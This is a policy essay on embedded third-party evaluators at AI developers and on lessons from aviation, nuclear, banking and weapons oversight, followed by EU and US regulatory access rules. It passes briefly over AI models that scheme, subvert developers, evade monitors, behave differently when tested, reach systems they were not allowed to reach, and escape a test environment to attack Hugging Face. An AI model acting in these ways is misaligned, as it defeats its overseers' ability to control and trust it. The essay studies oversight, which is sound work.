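To protect their secrets, companies have a stronger reason to restrict what evaluators publish than what they see. Details of a training method could help a competitor, but an evaluator may need them to judge whether the training rewarded deception. One solution is to let the evaluator examine everything relevant on a company laptop and then redact the report, although the public must then trust evidence it cannot see. Anthropic has largely taken this approach with METR.

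Security is a better reason to limit evaluators' access itself. An outsider who can copy a model's weights or read a complete description of its safeguards is another person thieves could bribe, deceive or hack. Company devices and supervised offices reduce much of this risk. Security is not a reason to stop an evaluator who is already inside from talking to an engineer.

Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff a month before OpenAI announced its pilots, so such access was possible even though, as OpenAI says, embedded evaluation has no settled standard. OpenAI may be justified in being more cautious, since models in its research environment had twice in recent months reached systems they were not supposed to reach. Those incidents are also a reason to let outsiders examine that environment closely.

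### What evaluators asked for

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews are the proposal furthest from OpenAI's terms, under which Apollo may speak only to approved employees and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. At Anthropic, METR's team can talk to staff much as colleagues do, but the published summaries do not guarantee confidentiality to employees who speak to the team.

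In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo proposed that a developer should be able to support four claims before it continues frontier development: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that models never tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. OpenAI accepted almost exactly these four subjects for Apollo's pilot, but not the persistent, deep access that Apollo had said evaluators would need to verify the claims. A team with four months and an agreed set of models might disprove one of the claims, but it would struggle to confirm that no model had ever attempted subversion.

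The AI Evaluator Forum, an association for the field, has published AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If other evaluators do the same, readers could compare how freely each one worked. That is difficult now because the agreements use different terms and some remain largely unpublished.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo also warned that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. No agreement announced so far appears to give an evaluator a vote on a training run or the power to stop one. METR's agreement with Anthropic provides for access and publication. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who can use or ignore them.

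Transluce's pilot comes closest to giving an evaluator a formal role in OpenAI's decisions. Transluce can take disputes about access, redactions or other conditions to OpenAI's executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can approach the committee directly if that fails. It will also give the committee its complete, unredacted findings, which could be valuable to part-time directors because management will not have edited them. But Transluce is assessing OpenAI's tests and has no mandate to recommend for or against a particular run.

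An evaluator's findings could still affect a run indirectly. METR will examine OpenAI's largest RL run, possibly while it is still under way. A finding of serious deception could trigger the pause in OpenAI's guidelines, but OpenAI's own staff would judge whether the finding undermined the safety case. Publishing the report could put pressure on them, but a run may end before the report is finished.

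### Who pays the evaluators, and who chooses them

Transluce's refusal of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access. OpenAI chose the four organisations, approves Transluce's individual staff and decides whether Transluce gets more access. It might never offer a second assessment to an evaluator that embarrassed it. The plants in Gujarat had similar power over the auditors they chose.

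Refusing developers' money also makes an evaluator dependent on donors. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was still seeking recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropic funders, and fundraising took up much of its leaders' time. Its partners then included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Any of them could easily have afforded those sums, so an evaluator short of funds might be tempted to take developers' money. A common fund like the one in Gujarat would address both problems, but somebody independent would have to run it and assign the evaluators.

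OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Declining so much money is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's owners may hope for another offer. Mowshowitz thinks that Goodfire's pilot looks much like contract work, which would be a useful service but a poor substitute for outside oversight.

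Capture can also happen through friendship and career prospects. METR's team at Anthropic will share offices and tools with the people whose work it assesses, and Anthropic might be an attractive next employer for some of them. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a developer they had assessed would preserve more knowledge than rotating them between companies, but might make them harder to recruit.

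The protections under discussion mostly aim to stop evaluators from taking a developer's secrets elsewhere. OpenAI screens Transluce's embedded staff for conflicts of interest. It has good reason to look for ties to its competitors, but less reason to worry about an evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI. Transluce's announcement does not mention a rule on evaluators later taking jobs at OpenAI.

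## Evidence from aviation, nuclear power, banking and nuclear weapons

Embedded evaluation of AI companies is a few months old, so nobody knows how it will work after ten years or after the first serious dispute. Governments have faced the same information asymmetry for much longer with aircraft makers, power companies, banks and weapons laboratories. They have tried several approaches, including letting a company's own experts make decisions on the public's behalf.

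### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

An airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it may carry passengers. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. At Boeing, these employees are called authorized representatives. The company pays them, but they act for the FAA and owe a duty to the public when they judge whether a system meets the agency's rules.

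The 737 MAX is the best-documented failure of this arrangement. The FAA certified it in March 2017, and two crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found no evidence that any of the four authorized representatives who knew about the test told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its tone calls for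 some caution, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records.

In 2013, Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan. In 2015, a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS. In 2016, a representative raised concerns about how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing did not address these concerns properly, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

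These exchanges are strong evidence that insiders know more. Almost three years before the first crash, someone at Boeing asked about the fault that later brought down two aircraft. This knowledge didn't prevent the crashes because the people who had it worked for the company that would have paid for acting on it.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, conducted at the height of the MAX's certification, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers had their own incentives. Boeing gave the MAX's chief engineer restricted stock options after the first flight, as thanks for keeping to the schedule.

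The FAA was a weak check on all this. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. FAA officials let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that the company had just made the software more powerful. The FAA had the legal power to issue the certificate, but Boeing had real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

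An outside reviewer with good engineers can still fail if its managers defer to the company. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documents that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical specialists at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% did not expect anyone to address safety concerns.

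### What the 2020 reform changed

The committee's inquiry led Congress to pass the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law kept delegation but tried to correct its worst faults. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each person who will act for it, whereas Boeing previously chose them. Supervisors who interfere with certification work face fines. For new critical systems, the FAA must check the underlying assumptions, such as how quickly pilots will react, before it delegates the decision.

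The duty to disclose is probably the most useful of these changes for AI because it addresses the problem Aghion and Tirole raise of subordinates who keep quiet. A developer with the same duty would have to hand over a bad test result even if it thought the result was misleading.

The representatives still work for Boeing, though. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations as still open, including one to update the rules for adding new technology to existing models, as Boeing did when it added MCAS to the 737.

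After the crashes, the FAA also took back some of the work and began issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each 737 MAX itself. In September 2025 it returned part of this job to Boeing, and the two have since issued certificates in alternate weeks. Inspectors can easily estimate the insiders' bias by comparing the problems found in Boeing's weeks with those found in the FAA's.

OpenAI's safety cases resemble the Boeing system, except that the employee who writes the dissent report has no legal duty to any regulator and would break company rules by sending it to one without permission. Delegation is also riskier for AI than for aviation. Authorized representatives apply detailed standards that engineers wrote after decades of accidents, while nobody has comparable standards for deciding whether a training run is safe. A model can attack other companies' computers while it is still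 being trained, whereas an aircraft cannot hurt anyone while it is still being designed. The FAA could also take back certification work because it had inspectors able to do it. A government that delegated the approval of training runs today would have far fewer people able to take that work back.

### Inspectors at every nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, with at least two at each plant and about 150 in all, including those at fuel facilities and construction sites. They visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company fixes the faults they find. Plant employees can bring safety concerns directly to the inspectors, whereas OpenAI's staff are not free to do the same with Apollo's researchers.

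Resident inspectors report to regional managers, who talk to them several times a week and oversee judgments about how serious a finding is. The inspectors know the plant best and supply the facts, but the managers, who do not live beside it, make the larger decisions. This gives the regulator much of the benefit of closeness with less risk of capture.

The NRC also tries to limit that risk directly. Inspectors usually live near the plant, but the agency discourages them from social activities involving plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the company. Inspectors spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and managers must document each inspector's objectivity in the annual performance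 review.

Rotation is the best-known safeguard, and the limit on how long inspectors may stay at one site has grown. The NRC (1997) credited a five-year limit with helping to keep inspectors objective, but was already planning to try seven. The seven-year limit lasted until September 2025. By then, one agency manual set a fixed limit while another allowed exceptions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) warned that this inconsistency could create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

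The commissioners then raised the limit to ten years, citing staffing rather than new evidence about how an inspector's judgment changes with time (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2025). Commissioner Hanson wrote that requiring inspectors to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill (*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025). NRC staff had assured the commissioners that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. In 2025, however, the agency missed its own target for giving resident inspectors experience at other sites, which it attributed to a government shutdown.

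The rules are more explicit at plants that make nuclear fuel. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) sets the same ten-year maximum and says inspectors should not normally return to the same facility, even after a posting elsewhere. Inspectors must spend at least 50 hours a year on visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, and must avoid a predictable pattern. The AI equivalent would be an evaluator who could open any run's monitoring records at any time without notice.

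### What residents can miss

Resident inspectors did not prevent one of the most serious lapses at an American nuclear plant. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over years while inspectors were on site. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had let the plant run past the date it first wanted for an inspection, largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The regulator had good access and the legal power to close the plant, but it hesitated because the evidence was uncertain and a shutdown was sure to be expensive.

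Resident inspectors see only part of what happens at a plant. According to the NRC's inspection manual (2026), the programme covers small samples, which inspectors choose for their importance to safety rather than at random. Choosing samples this way makes sense for a reactor, because engineers have decades of data on which parts matter most. It is more dangerous in AI, as OpenAI's misplaced monitors showed in July. An evaluator inside a developer would also need some random checks, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

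The NRC is now reducing inspection. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reported that the staff proposed cutting yearly inspection hours at a typical reactor from 2,018 to 1,245. The commissioners approved the changes in March but kept the two resident inspectors at each plant. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the 38% cut by the industry's improved performance over 25 years. AI developers have no such record, and a few years without incident would not provide one, because AI models' abilities change far more between generations than reactors do.

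### Plants that inspect each other

The nuclear industry also polices itself. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years, watch the work and rate the plant. INPO keeps the results confidential but tells the other companies' chief executives how each plant did. The industry's insurer considers the rating when setting premiums.

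*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees's study of INPO, takes its title from the companies' belief that a serious accident at any plant would threaten them all. In his account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after the regulator had shut it down. INPO had criticised the plant in private for years, but the owner had resisted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management had failed, and the top executives left.

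Peer review can also lead a regulator to do less checking of its own. The NRC gives plants a one-time reduction of 25% or 50% in certain inspections if they host a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency, although the NRC cannot observe the team's work. The commissioners want their staff to consider, after a review due in 2028, whether to update the NRC's agreement with INPO, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

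AI developers could copy INPO, and the Frontier Model Forum already gives them a place to share information, but competition is the obstacle. The power companies that founded INPO mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a visiting engineer from another company did not work for a rival. An OpenAI researcher who reviewed Anthropic's next training run would learn things that could help OpenAI win customers. INPO's confidentiality would also be harder to justify for companies that the public has less reason to trust.

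### Two sets of examiners for the same bank

Banking offers the best statistical evidence, because chance and administrative rules have created natural experiments. Many state-chartered American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. By law, the two take turns examining the bank, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compares the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks. The examiners take turns on a fixed schedule, regardless of a bank's condition, so a consistent difference between their ratings must come from the examiners. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. When federal examiners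 were in charge, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and had lower returns on assets.

The lenient ratings seem to have done harm. Banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government assistance in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners. This evidence is weaker than the comparison within each bank, because states also differ in other ways.

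The study comes close to isolating b, the bias in the earlier formula, while holding the examiners' access roughly constant. Agarwal and colleagues found that the difference between state and federal examiners was related to how much weight each gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their resources. They found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of jobs at the banks, which is what critics of regulators usually suspect. A national AI regulator could have a similar bias without any corruption if its government wanted the country's developers to stay ahead.

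### When supervision lapses

In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied the effects of losing bank examiners. In 1983, the federal agency that supervised savings and loan associations moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff chose not to move, and examinations in the region fell by about a third over the next year. The rules stayed the same, and the office moved for reasons unrelated to how risky the region's lenders were.

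Lenders in the region responded by growing faster, buying riskier assets and relying more on low-quality capital that existed mainly on paper. More of them later failed. Texas also had an oil and property slump in these years, so some would have failed anyway, but the slump does not explain why they took more risk beforehand. The result suggests that supervision works partly by deterrence. Counting the problems that examiners find will therefore understate the examiners' value, because an AI developer that expects a visit may not propose its most reckless runs.

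### Examiners who defer

Examiners have worked inside the largest banks for much of the year, as embedded evaluators now do at AI companies. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of these banks, asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor and former banker, to examine why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described a culture of deference in which examiners were slow to press banks on problems and reluctant to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus inside the New York Fed watered down their findings. One person told Beim's team that regulatory capture had set in within three weeks on the job.

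Three weeks is far shorter than any rotation rule allows for. It suggests that examiners can become deferential because their institution rewards deference, well before they have had time to befriend bankers, and that rotation would not fix this. Beim relied on interviews, which cannot show how many banks escaped action because of deference, but the New York Fed commissioned this criticism of itself and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

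Examiners can also find a problem and fail to act on it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not moved fast enough to make the bank fix its weaknesses. The supervisors knew enough by then, but they had no set threshold at which further findings would lead to a penalty.

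In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size until the bank repaired its management and risk controls. The limit stayed in place until 2025, and the bank kept serving customers throughout. A cap on the size of training runs would work similarly, because the developer could keep selling and studying its current models while it repaired its safeguards.

Bank examiners have advantages that an AI evaluator lacks. They apply a common rating scale to thousands of banks, and later defaults show whose ratings were too generous. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a disaster caused by one of them might be the first clear sign that the evaluators had been too lenient. Federal law bars an examiner with lead responsibility for a bank from taking a job there for a year after leaving the regulator, a safeguard that would transfer easily to AI evaluators.

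### Rival laboratories and cleared outsiders

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for judging secret designs that nobody can fully test. The United States last exploded one in 1992. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts, must judge every year whether the existing weapons remain safe and reliable. They rely on computer models, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and data from more than 1,000 past tests.

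The government founded Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the rivalry now serves as a check. Scientists at one laboratory review weapons the other designed, using their own computer codes and judgment. They have the expertise, the security clearance and an institutional interest in finding mistakes. Federal law also requires the laboratories to use red teams, groups of experts who challenge their assessments. The directors then report in writing to the secretaries of energy and defence, who pass the reports to the president.

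Each reviewing laboratory reads the other's argument and also repeats the work. Repeating it matters because a well-written safety case can contain errors that only a fresh calculation exposes. METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 served a similar purpose.

Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's work, but they share some biases. Both depend on the nuclear weapons programme for much of their income and would gain from new work on warheads. Livermore's reviewers are good at finding errors in Los Alamos calculations but are less likely to question whether the programme is necessary. AI developers who reviewed each other would have the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI tried a limited form of mutual review in 2025, when they tested each other's publicly available models with far less access than the weapons laboratories give each other.

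JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists founded in 1960, provides an outside check on the weapons laboratories. Its members hold security clearances and spend part of each summer on questions from the government. In 2006 the group reviewed the laboratories' research on how plutonium ages. Earlier estimates had put the life of warheads' plutonium cores at about 45 to 60 years, and the laboratories had raised this to at least 85 years for most types. JASON concluded that most types would last more than 100 years. This weakened the case for a large new factory to make cores, which would have brought the weapons complex money and work.

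The following year JASON reviewed plans for a new warhead that the laboratories said they could certify without a test explosion. It concluded that they needed to do substantially more work before anyone could be confident of that. JASON had no power to stop the warhead, but its opinion helped inform Congress, which then refused to fund the project. Nobody can check most of these conclusions by setting off a weapon, so the evidence that JASON was right is limited to later research and the laboratories' own agreement.

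JASON has kept its independence partly by choosing its own members. In 2002 a Pentagon research agency tried to add people it had selected, JASON refused, and the agency stopped funding the group. Another Pentagon office took over the funding but dropped the group in 2019, and the nuclear weapons agency then began funding it. An evaluator that depends on one client for money or access can lose both by refusing that client's demands, and JASON survived because it found other clients. OpenAI approves the individual members of Transluce's team, a power that JASON refused to give the Pentagon.

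A warhead design stays the same for decades and ages slowly, so reviewers can take months, but an AI developer may train several successors to a model in that time. Unlike a warhead, an AI model learns and may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Los Alamos and Livermore also belong to the same government, which can order them to share everything, while AI developers keep their methods from one another to protect their business. Governments could lend cleared reviewers to developers instead, but they would need people with enough recent experience of frontier training to review a developer's work as Livermore reviews that of Los Alamos.

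### What the four fields share

Each field combines some of the same safeguards, though none has them all.

| Safeguard | Aviation | Nuclear power | Banking | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on site | Company employees act for the FAA | At least two residents at each plant | Examiners inside the largest banks | Both laboratories have permanent expert staff; JASON studies each question for a few weeks |
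| Rotation | Boeing and the FAA alternate weeks for some certificates | Ten-year limit, with a week elsewhere each year | State and federal examiners take turns | None needed for the rival laboratory; JASON takes a new set of questions each year |
| Independent pay | No, Boeing pays its representatives | Yes, though plants pay fees towards inspection | Yes, though some regulators live on fees from banks | Yes for JASON, but from the agencies it advises |
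| Rival experts | Foreign regulators | INPO and international teams | A second regulator for the same bank | The other laboratory |
| Power to stop work | FAA can refuse certificates and ground aircraft | NRC can shut a plant | Regulators can limit or close a bank | The president and Congress, not the reviewers |

Rival experts were useful in every field, both for technical advice and for putting pressure on regulators. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, which made it harder for the FAA to keep waiting. A single AI regulator, or a single favoured evaluator, would have no rival to put this kind of pressure on it. Even METR would need another evaluator with similar access to check its work.

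Paying overseers independently of the companies they oversee seems necessary but not sufficient. Boeing's representatives, paid by the company, kept quiet about what they knew. But publicly paid staff at the NRC, the FAA and the New York Fed also deferred to the companies they oversaw. The Gujarat reform combined independent pay with other measures.

Rotation protects against a slower danger, but knowledge is lost when people move on. The banks' version is the most promising for AI because it rotates institutions as well as people. Two evaluators could take turns reviewing one developer's training runs, with the same access and standards, and their disagreements would show which was more lenient. Each would also inherit the other's files, so the knowledge would not leave with the team.

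The power to stop work rarely settled a decision by itself, but it made the other safeguards more effective. INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant changed little until the NRC closed the plant, and JASON's doubts had influence because Congress controlled the funding. Regulators whose only option was a shutdown hesitated to order one, as at Davis-Besse, while the Federal Reserve was able to limit Wells Fargo's growth for seven years.

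## What regulators and cleared reviewers can see

A resident inspector at an American nuclear plant can read the operators' logs without asking the owner. Officials who oversee AI developers are only beginning to get similar rights, and lawmakers wrote most of them with finished models in mind. To judge a training run before it starts, an official has to know that it is coming and understand the evidence. The table shows what advance notice the main measures give officials.

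| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What officials can learn before a run starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Notice that a very large model is coming, and documents on request if the Act applies |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer's general safety framework and periodic summaries of the risks of internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus a register of developers |
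| US Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill introduced in September 2025 | Code, training data and weights on request, if officials know whom to ask |
| US and UK testing agreements | Voluntary | Whatever the company offers |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Whatever the company offers |

### Europe's powers on paper

The European Union has gone furthest in giving regulators access. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating a serious risk to the EU as a whole. A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or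 obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, access to the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change its state during a test. This access may equal or exceed what the developer gives its own employees. METR has similar access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and correct the model's answers to them.

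These powers require an existing model. Before pre-training, the Commission could at most ask for plans, forecasts and descriptions of safeguards. A long reinforcement learning run starts from a checkpoint that testers could examine, but the Act exempts research, testing and development that happen before a model reaches the market. A Commission official said the office would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Specialists doubt that the Act covers even such incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

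Kwon and Casper (2026) read the Act more broadly in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of its recitals treats a model as on the market once the company has built it into such a system. The Act would therefore cover a model that staff in the EU use for their daily work, even if no customer ever saw it. Kwon and Casper add that the exemption for scientific research should not protect a model that speeds up commercial development. On this reading, which is still untested, the Commission could question a developer about a model that is helping to build its successor, but the successor would stay outside the rules until it came into use.

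One provision, Article 52, can apply before training begins. It gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass a threshold of computing power that frontier models easily exceed. A developer planning a large pre-training run would usually know this before starting. But the Commission learns from the notice only that a model is coming, not whether the run is safe. The Commission's guidelines also treat later training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a new round of reinforcement learning on an old base model would probably need no new notice. A company might not have to notify the Commission at all about a model it never meant to offer to anyone.

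The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, requires companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But they don't have to send regulators a detailed report with test results until the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper note that for a model that stays in-house, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework. A company must reassess a model when it has reason to think its earlier safety argument no longer holds, but the company judges that for itself, and a long series of small changes might never trigger a reassessment.

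The code also expects signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators. A signatory may skip this step if the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. Anthropic already judges many new models by comparison with older ones, so it could often claim the first exemption.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers three weeks after receiving them, when it sent companies requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them by then. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received one (Boursorama's *IA : après une série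 d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)).

Many of the requests concerned copyright. Others covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems. They also covered what access outside evaluators get and what the company does about the evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The question about recommendations is the most useful for approval decisions, since none of the private embedding agreements gives an evaluator a vote.

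It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq also explains that, at least under the rules for AI systems that the office supervises directly, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading reply. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that every company had replied (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

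Virkkunen was less satisfied with what the Commission knew about the summer's incidents. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Both had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said these were incomplete and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She also said the companies themselves sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but staff found it only in August, and until then a regulator relying on the company's reports could not have known about it.

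By September the Commission was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, because it does not want to depend only on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It may still need US cooperation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, Enisa, tests the leading models, but it waited months for access because the United States had briefly stopped exports of them. An EU official conceded that this could happen again, and another said that Europe's dependence on the United States influences how it enforces the Act (ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*).

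### American state laws

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly than the European rules do. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they assess the risk that a model used in-house might evade oversight. They must review that assessment before using a model "extensively" inside the company, though the law does not define "extensively". They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of these risks, normally every three months.

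Kwon and Casper object that the state gets summaries instead of the underlying test results and cannot independently check those summaries. The timing is also poorly suited to approving training runs, because a six-week reinforcement learning run can start and finish between two summaries. A developer that decides for itself which model changes matter may also conclude that it has nothing to report.

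SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow too. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger it, because the law defines a critical safety incident in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, where California allows 15 days. It also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. Unlike SB 53, the version of the act that Kwon and Casper examined in January 2026 does not protect whistleblowers.

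Other proposals would have private reviewers do the work. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, surveys them. Some would create independent verification organisations to certify models against set requirements, and others would have a government body approve AI systems before release. Private certifiers would spare a state from hiring many specialists of its own, but if developers chose and paid them, the certifiers would have the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat before the reform. CDT also warns that badly drafted rules may protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

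### What Washington can see

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the federal government the deepest access. The Department of Energy could ask developers for their code, training data and weights. The bill would enforce this by barring companies that don't comply from deploying their models, but it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access. Kwon and Casper conclude that a developer could violate the law, use a powerful model in-house for years, and face no penalty.

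For now, federal officials test models with the companies' permission. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models before and after release with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As Haven (2024) noted in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, the full text was not public, and the announcement did not specify what would happen if a company disregarded the results. Testing just before release is too late to affect the decision to train that model, though it could inform the decision to train the next one.

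Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor with good access might learn a lot, but no court can enforce the accord, so officials cannot be sure they will hear what the auditor finds.

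### The circular problem

Kwon and Casper found a circular problem behind many of these gaps. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity before demanding information about it and checking whether the company has complied. For a model that never leaves the company, establishing coverage requires facts that only the company knows, such as how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and how staff use it. The regulator cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

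Suppose a little-known company trains a model large enough for the Senate bill to cover, and uses it only to automate its own research. The bill would require the company to hand over its code and weights on request, but nobody at the Department of Energy would know to ask. If the company had released the model, its customers, competitors and the press would have drawn attention to it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are too prominent to hide like this, but officials can still be unaware of particular runs. A right to read any document is little use to officials who don't know the document exists. In May 2026, officials on both sides of the Atlantic had no reason to ask about the research runs that produced the model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release that model.

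The solution is to require developers to report without being asked. New York's register partly does this, since the state will know which companies to watch, though not which models they are running. Kwon and Casper also suggest triggers that a company would find hard to dispute, such as the total computing power it uses to run a model. These are easy to check but may be poor measures of danger. For approval decisions, the equivalent would be to require developers to report every planned training run above a certain size and attach the safety case. This need not be a great burden, since OpenAI has itself proposed safety cases for reinforcement learning runs.

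A developer might still fail to report a run, and Kwon and Casper think staff may be the only reliable source of information about such violations. SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed an unreported run might not be protected.

Officials also need to know what to ask for. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what developers should disclose about models they use in-house. The paper's own list includes how long models work without human direction, whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors, and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. An official could use that share to judge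 how far the current model is already shaping its successor.

### Finding people who can read the evidence

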